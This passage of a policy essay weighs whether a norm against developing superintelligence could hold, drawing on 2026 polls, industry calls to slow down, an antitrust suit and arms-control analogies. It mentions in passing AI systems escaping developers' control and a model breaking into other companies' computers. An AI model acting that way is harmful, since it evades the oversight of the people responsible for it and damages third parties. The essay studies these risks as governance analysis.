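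Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objected to the Statement for a different reason, arguing that any serious attempt to enforce it would require a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This defends the Statement as a declaration of principle but doesn't answer Ball's worry about enforcement, because a ban on superintelligence would require tracking every powerful chip in the world, a much larger task than inspecting factories.

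The worry is reasonable, since the 2025 draft would have governments monitor data centres and researchers. Its drafters argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, since anyone who doubts that would be accepting the surveillance for little benefit.

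### China, and what has been agreed so far

The most common political objection is that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Supporters' own figures give this some weight. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The gap may be smaller now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the leading public models.

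The drafters conclude that a ban must cover every country. The American bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but its summary doesn't make the ban depend on China adopting one. Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That 1987 treaty is a fair example of rivals making a deal, but inspectors could count the missiles the two men agreed to scrap. The United States also left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

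At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). "Joint guardrails" followed in November, but neither agreement bans building superintelligence.

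The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading, because the dialogue is about AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the whole technology. Anyone who now proposes to ban superintelligence will have to explain that the ban would not cover chatbots.

Supporters of a ban can still see the talks as a beginning. Scher and colleagues describe one possible route to their treaty in stages. In the first, the United States and China would, among other things, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems, which would be a norm against use. The second stage includes secure communication between their officials, and the two governments would negotiate the ban on large training runs only in the third.

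## Whether stigma attaches to building frontier AI

Scher and colleagues' plan to prevent superintelligence depends partly on making the forbidden research socially unacceptable. People can worry about AI, or want strict laws for it, without thinking less of those who build it, just as most air passengers want strict safety rules and still respect pilots. The polls that campaigners often cite to show that the public is already on their side therefore don't necessarily show stigma.

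### Worry about the pace of AI

In a survey of 2,140 people on 24–28 September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

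People were about as worried before the summer's incidents. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey of 17–23 February, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly. The Hugging Face breach came between this survey and the later one and seems to have changed opinion little, though the results are not strictly comparable because Pew also counted 16 per cent who were not sure. YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent with a similar question on 9–11 May.

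Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 60 per cent of registered voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. A similar share objected to the pace of development, so many respondents probably don't distinguish between the two. None of these questions was about whether it is wrong to build the most powerful models.

### Support for rules

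Support for government action is even broader. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

The polling firm Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. In results released on 9 September, 68 per cent supported pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, and 25 per cent were opposed, Common Dreams reported. Among Republicans, 63 per cent were in favour. But the firm apparently asked about both measures together, so voters who supported only the pause could not say so.

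### The standing of developers

Distrust of AI developers is easy to find. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 March 2026, reported that trust in AI remained low. According to Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, only 5 per cent of Americans thought that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. But distrust is milder than stigma, since people might distrust bankers and still be pleased if their daughter got a job at a bank.

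A stigma would make it harder for companies to hire. They do not usually publish how many candidates turn them down or why, so outsiders mostly see announced departures. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic, and called on colleagues to rethink their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind after seven years and rejected offers from other AI companies, but his objection was to the power these companies were gathering.

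These are a few people in an industry that employs thousands. Evan Hubinger, who helps to lead alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning while employed there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Someone who can say this openly and keep working in the industry is probably not in disgrace with his colleagues.

The funding and language around frontier AI also show little sign of shame. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Sanders accused the companies of "investing tens of billions of dollars" in technology that nobody can control. He meant this as a rebuke, but the spending also shows that condemnation has not cut off funding. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist, now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence, as Notebookcheck mentions, whereas a chemist would be unlikely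 to name a company after nerve gas, even with a promise of safety.

### Miller's case for a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that stigma could slow AI more than even very strict regulation could. He expected AI to make people angry by taking their jobs, producing sexual material that disgusted them, and helping criminals and terrorists kill. He thought this anger would then spread from the technology to anyone who worked on it, paid for it or supplied it.

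Researchers would be the first to leave, because friends would avoid them and their parents would be ashamed of them. Miller thinks they would be easy to drive out, since they are used to admiration and could earn good money in computer games or cybersecurity instead. Ethical investors would drop AI, as some have dropped tobacco. If a large company owned a small AI laboratory, its share price would fall, and it might sell or close the laboratory. Chip suppliers, banks and law firms would stay away for fear of being stigmatized too.

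The companies would also lose political protection. Politicians find it easier to ban something that voters already condemn, and Miller doubts that police would enforce a ban against very rich companies unless they believed it was just. Ordinary people would report secret projects run by their neighbours and relatives, which would partly substitute for inspections.

Some of the conditions Miller describes are present. Sanders reports that 70 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But most of Miller's triggers are harms that come from using AI, so anger about its use would have to extend to its development. That did not happen with nuclear weapons. Miller's own example of poison gas has the same weakness, since governments banned its use in 1925 but did not ban its manufacture until 1993.

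### Whether shaming researchers would work

Critics of Miller reply that scientists are hard to shame even over weapons. People came to abhor germ warfare, yet influential Soviet biologists asked for military work because it would pay for their research. Shame ought to affect AI researchers more, because they have public reputations and can easily change employers, while weapons scientists often work in secret for a government that protects them. But He Jiankui's colleagues disowned him quickly because nearly all of them already agreed that what he had done was unacceptable, and AI researchers have no such agreement about training a larger model.

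Attacks may also harden the people they target. When critics brought up Nazi officials in a discussion of AI staff, an alignment researcher at OpenAI called the comparison abhorrent and doubted that such tactics would work. Calling someone evil forces onlookers to side with either the accuser or the accused, and a small movement is likely to lose. The movement would also be attacking its best sources, since much of the public evidence that AI is dangerous comes from people who build it.

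Miller answers that ten years of polite persuasion have failed. He also thinks that most people already agree with him but don't know how many others do. The polls support only part of this. A majority thinks AI is moving too fast, but people can think that without thinking its developers are wicked. Some people who share Miller's fears would condemn the work but not the person, which would at least let researchers stop with dignity.

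A further objection is that careful people would leave first. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are unusually careful about safety. A stigma drives out half of the careful ones and a tenth of the rest:

150 + 70 = 220 departures

In this invented example, the company has lost more than a fifth of its researchers, which should slow it down. But only 150 of the remaining 780 are careful, so the share of careful researchers has fallen from 30 per cent to 19 per cent. Turner's departure fits this pattern, since he said that stopping AI from killing everyone was "literally my day job". Whether the public ends up safer depends on how much the careful staff were achieving. Miller thinks that safety staff mainly make the companies look respectable. If so, little is lost when they leave.

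### Calls to slow down from people who are still building

The industry's own staff have begun to say that AI development should be slower. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that employees, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff. The 1,200 signatories could be nearly a quarter of that number, though some signatories may not be technical and the companies have probably grown since.

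The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies. Amodei can endorse this norm while running Anthropic, so it does not yet condemn what the company does.

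In September, several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would make developing superintelligence a crime. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to "playing such games" with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was not speaking for his employer, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both supported a law that would bind everyone, which is different from refusing to do the work themselves.

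Some leaders of companies building frontier AI have also supported slowing down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July he had discussed the "need" to do so. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in early August and released it on 3 September, the day Sanders first announced his planned bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Nine days later, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

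This can look like hypocrisy. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. The leaders' explanation is that no company can slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

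Some invented payoffs show how the dilemma works and what stigma could do about it. Two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then pays better whatever the rival does, because 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Now suppose that a company which races while its rival holds back loses 2 in staff, contracts and reputation. Racing alone is worth only

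4 − 2 = 2

which is less than the 3 it would get by slowing down too. But if both are racing, neither stands out and neither pays the penalty, so each still prefers 1 to 0. The stigma could keep a slowdown going once it had started, but the companies would first need some way to start together.

By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, the leaders' excuses are still some evidence of an emerging norm, since ordinary businesses don't have to explain why they keep improving their products. The AI companies seem to accept that they need to justify racing, and they cite competition as the reason.

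### A lawsuit against slowing down together

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, in violation of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They argue that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

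The plaintiffs point mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders agreed with it. They also cite the July statement, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

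This rules out an agreement between the companies to slow down together, which is what they most need. Each may slow down alone, though the prisoner's dilemma discourages it, or wait for a government that has so far been unwilling to act. Amodei had recognized this difficulty, and wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them.

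A norm differs from an agreement, and public statements of support do not prove that the four leaders made a deal. But competitors usually learn that they share a norm by telling each other so. If the companies' lawyers now advise them to keep quiet, each will find it harder to know whether the others would hold back. The biologists who renounced mirror bacteria could agree openly because they had no subscribers who could complain of a worse product. A norm among individual AI researchers would probably be safer from such suits than one among companies, since a researcher who refuses a job is not restricting what a rival may sell.

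The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. Fear of AI can therefore lead people to support a norm of restraint, or to oppose one if they distrust those who would keep it.

### Uses that people can see

Stigma attaches much more readily to particular uses of AI than to building it. The taboos Schneider proposes in *A case for AI taboos* include sending another person a chatbot's raw output and giving a bot a human name. He describes a young software developer who asked a senior colleague for advice and received a pasted chatbot answer that the developer could have obtained himself. The sender was known, the recipient felt insulted, and anyone who heard the story could judge what the sender had done. Schneider notes that people who boast about their AI chats online already risk public mockery.

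The same contrast between objecting to uses of AI and objecting to its development exists inside the industry. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. The signatories were worried about surveillance and autonomous weapons. They could condemn those uses without condemning their own jobs, which would be much harder if they objected to building the models.

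Training a model gives people little to condemn, because it happens inside a data centre and outsiders can't tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. The 2026 incidents did have victims, but most people would blame the attacks on careless testing, as Ciaran Martin did.

Data centres, however, are visible, and people live near them. According to a figure Sanders cites, 65 per cent of Americans oppose new ones in their community. William Lawrence, a founder of the environmental group Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, and he wants to pause both data centres and the development of AI models. This local opposition somewhat resembles the campaign against nuclear tests, in which fallout gave people a local reason to oppose a stage of development. But people who object to a data centre over electricity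 or noise may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere.

### How to recognise a development taboo

The signs below concern how people treat those who build AI, because more polls about the pace of AI would not settle whether a taboo was forming.

| Where to look | A taboo is forming if | It is not forming if |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Most people think it wrong to work on superintelligence, or would be ashamed of a relative who did | Most people want AI to slow down but would be proud of that relative |
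| Hiring | Candidates refuse offers on moral grounds, and companies must pay more to replace them | Researchers who resign in protest soon join or found another frontier company |
| Investment | Funds refuse to own developers that are making money | Funds sell only when profits disappoint |
| Companies' language | Developers deny that they are building superintelligence | They use the word to attract investors |
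| A company that breaks ranks | Customers, universities and rivals cut ties over a training run that hurt nobody | They wait for an accident, or copy the company |

The last row is the strictest test, because it separates disgust at building the system from anger about what it later did. By late 2026, companies' language was evidence against a taboo, and investment showed no sign of one.

If AI companies denied that they were building superintelligence, or stopped using the word, they might be ashamed of the project or might only want to avoid prosecution under a new law. They could also continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, and outsiders would then know less about the work than they do now.

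Better evidence of a taboo against building frontier AI would come from someone who resented it, as Dulles resented the nuclear taboo. It would be convincing if an AI executive told his board that he could no longer hire good researchers because they thought the work was shameful.

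## What decides whether a norm can hold at the development stage

Shame among researchers would help sustain a norm against building frontier AI. Earlier norms also depended on how visible the forbidden work was, how many people could do it and how badly they wanted the result. The table compares the norms on these and related points. Its ratings of demand and of how easily outsiders can tell forbidden from lawful work are rough judgements.

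| Norm | Stage forbidden | Inspection | Demand | Telling it from lawful work | Known breaches | Harm before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear taboo | First use | None, but an explosion is obvious | Occasional for use, strong for deterrence | Easy | None since 1945 | Fallout from tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Manufacture, by most members | Regular, at declared sites | Strong in a few states | Hard until a late stage | North Korea left, then tested; Iran's past work is in dispute | Fallout from tests |
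| Geneva Protocol (1925), on gas | Use in war | None | Moderate | Mostly easy | Ethiopia, Iran–Iraq war | Local accidents |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Every stage from development to use | Regular, at declared sites | Weak in most states | Hard | Syria, Novichok | Local accidents |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development and possession | None | Weak in the United States, strong in the Soviet Union | Very hard | Soviet programme | Deaths at Sverdlovsk |
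| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer | None | Weak | Hard for dazzlers | None confirmed | Slight |
| Heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy | National regulators | Some, and growing | Clear on paper, hidden inside a clinic | He Jiankui's trial | Little |
| Mirror bacteria | Making them, and two late steps | Funders' checks | Weak | Easy at the late steps | None known | Possibly global |
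| Proposed bans on superintelligence | Development | Chip monitoring, in the 2025 draft treaty | Very strong | Hard by purpose, easier by computing power | No rule in force | Intrusions so far, possibly global |

The nuclear taboo, the protocol on blinding lasers and the norm on mirror bacteria have no confirmed breach. Few people badly wanted the lasers or the bacteria, and nobody could fire a nuclear weapon in secret.

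*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed: a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, a horror of the weapon that outweighs its military value, a way to check on other states, and few states whose agreement is needed. The list concerns governments and weapons. A norm against developing a technology also depends on how much lawful work resembles the prohibited work and whether the technology has harmed anyone yet.

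### Whether outsiders can see the work

A gas attack leaves casualties that outsiders can see, but development usually happens indoors, so they learn of it only through an inspection, a defector or an accident.

Governments may not use a right to inspect even when they have one. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but nobody has ever conducted one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), even though inspectors doubted Syria's declaration for more than a decade. This may be partly because a government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would look foolish and might face a similar demand in return.

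Large AI training runs are easier to see than most development work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments can probably see each other's leading projects as long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than a dozen nuclear agreements and focuses on large training runs because they are so visible.

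How good the checks must be depends on what a government expects to gain by cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models two states that must each decide whether to build superintelligence. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. A state that builds alone gets only 2, because it risks war and losing control of the system, and the state that held back gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

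10p > 2p + (1 − p)

p must exceed 1/9, or about 11 per cent, and even poor inspections could provide that much confidence. But if a state expects to gain 9 by building alone, p must exceed 50 per cent, and if it expects to gain 10 or more, no amount of confidence is enough. The optimistic result therefore requires leaders to fear superintelligence even when they would own it.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual use

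A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, yet states have limited missiles, warships and nuclear material. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe try to explain why some dual-use technologies are much harder to control than others.

Their theory starts from a dilemma. An agreement has to allow enough inspection for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn the host's other secrets. Two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to do both.

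*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian activity. It is high when the military version of a technology differs from the civilian version in appearance, development and deployment, and when converting the civilian version to military use takes a long time. If distinguishability is low, states need closer inspections.

*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. When integration is high, each inspection can reveal more information the host wants to protect. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones, for example, may also learn how the firm builds power systems for commercial ones.

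The two properties give four combinations:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | States need inspections and can tolerate them, as with nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Inspections are risky but often unnecessary, as with warships and lasers | States need inspections but cannot tolerate them, as with cyber weapons |

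Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" and place biotechnology since 1953 in it. Chemical weapons are a mixed case, because armies confined them to specialised units while civilian chemistry spread throughout the economy. Chemical companies therefore pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

The two researchers tested the theory on 24 military technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. They rated 23 cases as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. They did the rating themselves, and some of it is generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no agreement has ever limited them, but the reason may be that governments had little wish to limit them.

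Technologies that moved from one category to another are better evidence, since the rival governments stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and were launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

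Space weapons became harder to restrict over time. In 1967, when satellites had few uses and American intelligence could identify them fairly easily, a treaty banned strategic weapons in orbit. Within about ten years, armies and businesses relied on satellites for many tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

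Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about which agreements states can negotiate and check, which is not quite the same as whether a norm holds. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. War on the Rocks adds that ordinary politics, including companies' fear for their secrets, also helped to sink the later talks on inspections. But Vaynman and Volpe would expect that fear with such a widely used technology, so the two explanations overlap.

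### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. Evidence of a military purpose would be deep in a system's code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would refuse because the same code might reveal much about their other weapons and their companies' products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they build. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which is a serious drawback if the damage can happen during training.

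*The Manhattan Trap* accepts this conclusion for AI in general but not for superintelligence. Building a superintelligence would take the very largest data centres, so outsiders could distinguish the project from most civilian AI work, and no economy depends on superintelligence because it does not exist yet. Governments could also keep the training chips separate from the chips that run military AI, so inspectors would see less of the military work. The paper acknowledges that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power.

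The prospects for a norm against developing superintelligence look worse under Vaynman and Volpe's four tests of distinguishability. Outsiders could see a data centre without knowing whether it was training a superintelligence or next year's chatbot, because both would require an enormous facility and the same methods. The finished systems might also run in the same buildings, and turning a commercial model into a dangerous one might take only some further training.

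The limit on computing power that Scher and colleagues propose applies regardless of what a model is for, so it also forbids some harmless models. Negotiators can soften it with exceptions, but each exception again requires someone to judge a model's purpose. A treaty can make forbidden work easier to recognise by also banning some work that would otherwise be allowed, but the people who wanted to do that work will then oppose the treaty.

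Integration is also rising as companies use AI for more of their own work, so an inspector who visited a data centre might see customers' data and a firm's research methods as well as its training runs. If AI develops as satellites did, governments would find an agreement easier to reach now than in ten years. They could also try to repeat what happened with missiles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart, so that inspectors could check them later.

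### Whether states ban only what they do not want

Sceptics say that governments give up only weapons they have no use for, and much of the table fits this view. The great powers agreed to destroy their poison gas but kept their nuclear weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, treats this contrast as the best illustration of when states want arms control. Armies had doubts about blinding lasers, and hardly anyone had a use for mirror bacteria.

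Price and Tannenwald reply that the weapons were useful. They think gas would have been a great help at Dunkirk and on D-Day, and even the most cautious assessments of American wartime tests found that it would work against Japanese soldiers in caves. Between the world wars, the United States did more than any other country to get gas banned, although its officials recognised that the country would be giving up an advantage.

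They also warn against concluding in hindsight that an unused weapon wasn't very useful, since the taboo may be why armies looked for alternatives. For example, they attribute part of the American drive for accurate conventional weapons to the wish to avoid needing nuclear ones. The conventional weapons then made nuclear weapons look less necessary.

This answer works well for norms against use but much less well for norms against development, because the states that held back from using gas and nuclear weapons went on making them. The Soviet Union developed a weapon it badly wanted despite having promised not to.

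The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better counterexample. West Germany had an advanced nuclear industry and feared the Soviet army. In 1967 its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Still, West German demand for a bomb was weaker than it might have been, because the country belonged to NATO and was protected by American nuclear weapons.

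*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and commercial rivalry both drive AI development, which would therefore continue if only armies or only companies agreed to slow down. It also argues that AI has no close substitute in either field. An army that gave up poison gas could use artillery instead, but a company that gave up frontier AI would have nothing similar to sell.

People may also break a norm because they feel bound by another one. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) studies General Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against the Japanese and argues that a taboo restrains individuals much less when it conflicts with other norms. An AI researcher who feels obliged to help cure diseases, or to stop a hostile country from developing the technology first, may face a similar conflict.

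The nine cases in the table are too few to show how much demand matters relative to other factors. Only four are norms already in force against making something, and nobody can yet make mirror bacteria. The cases also influenced each other, since campaigners against lasers borrowed the stigma of gas. Price and Tannenwald admit that they did not study "noncases", meaning taboos that might have formed but never did, such as a shared taboo on machine guns, which would have greatly benefited the armies of the First World War. Vaynman and Volpe include failures such as drones, but they count agreements, not norms. A different selection of cases could easily change how important demand appears.

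### How many people could do it

A development norm is much easier to keep when few groups are able to break it. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each capable group has a 99 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others. With five groups, the chance that all of them do so is

0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.95

With 100 groups it is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

This matters most when one breach could be disastrous, as with mirror bacteria. By contrast, a government that poisons a dissident breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention but does not undo the destruction of other countries' stockpiles.

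Few companies can train frontier models today, and they depend on even fewer chip makers. More companies will be able to train them if training keeps getting cheaper, and anyone who stole a finished model would not need to train one. Most developers are also in the private sector. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

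Having only a few countries with the technology does not guarantee agreement, either. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could make the same objection to a ban on superintelligence that left American companies with the best existing models.

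### Victims and clear lines

Campaigners against gas could point to blinded soldiers, and campaigners against nuclear tests to contaminated milk. Several works in Hatz's review observe that AI has had no shared shock like Hiroshima. But victims alone don't always turn the public against a weapon. Most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima at first.

Victims may not be strictly necessary for a norm, either. Price and Tannenwald suggest that gas became so disreputable mainly because governments had banned it before modern chemical weapons existed. This supports making rules early, though this ban failed the first time a war tested it. The scientists who renounced mirror bacteria had no victims to cite and relied on technical arguments, but they mostly had to persuade other scientists. A campaign against superintelligence has to persuade voters and investors too. If they are persuaded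 only after a catastrophe, the norm will come too late to prevent it.

A simple rule also helps a norm hold. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Thomas Schelling, a strategist quoted by Price and Tannenwald, saw American experts reject the idea unanimously and without argument. The rule "no nuclear explosions" is so clear that people applied it even to explosions meant to do good. The 2017 criteria for heritable genome editing were much vaguer, and He Jiankui could claim to have met them all.

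A simple line is harder to draw for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states might be able to control specific uses. A limit on computing power is precise, but people may find it hard to feel horror when someone exceeds it, especially if officials keep lowering it.

### When a weak ban on development is better than a strong ban on use

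Some invented numbers show how the choice between the two kinds of norm depends on when the harm occurs. Let D be the expected harm before anyone deliberately uses a technology, for example through accidents, and let M be the expected harm from its use. A use norm of strength u prevents that share of M and none of D, so it leaves

D + (1 − u)M

A development norm of strength d stops that share of the work, and with it the same share of both harms. It leaves

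(1 − d)(D + M)

The development norm does better when

d > uM / (D + M)

Suppose the total harm is 100 and a very strong use norm has u = 0.9. If most of the harm comes from use (D = 10, M = 90), a development norm prevents more harm than the use norm only when d exceeds 0.81. If most of the harm comes earlier (D = 70, M = 30), d only has to exceed 0.27. A development norm that stopped half the work would leave a harm of 50 in both cases, while the use norm would leave 19 in the first and 73 in the second.

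Much of the disagreement about AI is therefore about D. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing chatbots has little reason to want a development norm unless it would be nearly as strong as a use norm, but someone who expects developers to lose control of their own systems can reasonably support a ban even if many developers would evade it.

The formula leaves out that a use norm may also deter developers, as the protocol on blinding lasers may have done. Suppose that, with D = 70 and M = 30, the use norm prevents half of all projects from starting. It then leaves 36.5 instead of 73, and a development norm does better only if d exceeds 0.635. A use norm would probably deter far fewer than half of AI projects, because developers have so many lawful customers.

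A ban on development can also push the remaining work into secrecy, where people may take less care. Suppose secrecy doubles D for the projects that continue. The ban now leaves

(1 − d)(140 + 30) = 170(1 − d)

The ban improves on the original use norm, which leaves 73, only if d exceeds about 0.57. If d is below about 0.41, the ban leaves more than 100, so it does more harm than having no norm.

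The historical evidence for this worry is limited. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons long before the Biological Weapons Convention, so Compound 19 might have been just as careless without a treaty. But secrecy itself can be harmful. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of early nuclear policy Hatz reviews, argue that it can severely damage how an organisation deliberates. A hidden AI laboratory also could not invite outside testers, and it would have a strong reason not to warn a company whose computers its model had broken into.

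Governments can adopt both norms, as they did for poison gas in 1993. Comparing the two then mainly helps them decide where to put their money and inspectors.

### Where the nuclear and biological analogies fail

Hatz collects objections from critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons, who point out that AI is software, that it changes quickly and that private companies lead its development. Chips, like uranium, are a scarce ingredient that governments can track, but they are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because a thief can make as many copies of a stolen model as he likes, which he can't do with stolen plutonium.

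The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest over it as an industrial competition for computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a fair objection to treating AI models like warheads, but inspectors could count computing hardware and chip factories because they are physical.

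Governments could also condemn the use of nuclear weapons while tolerating the arsenals. The same compromise would offer much less protection against AI models, which can do harm during training and testing. Hatz still defends the nuclear comparison, partly because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

Biology looks like a closer parallel to AI, since germs can also escape and the same equipment has good and bad uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with the Biological Weapons Convention and predicts that military AI will be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and developers change it quickly. That is probably right about finished systems. But the largest training runs seem easier to verify than biological weapons work, at least for now, because a frontier data centre, unlike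 an anthrax laboratory, can't fit into an ordinary building.

The more serious problem is that the Convention's prohibitions depend on the purpose of the work, and the developers of a superintelligence might have excellent intentions and still lose control of it. The norm against making mirror bacteria applies whatever the maker's intentions, so it is a better model for AI, but it has never been applied to companies that were already selling intermediate products.
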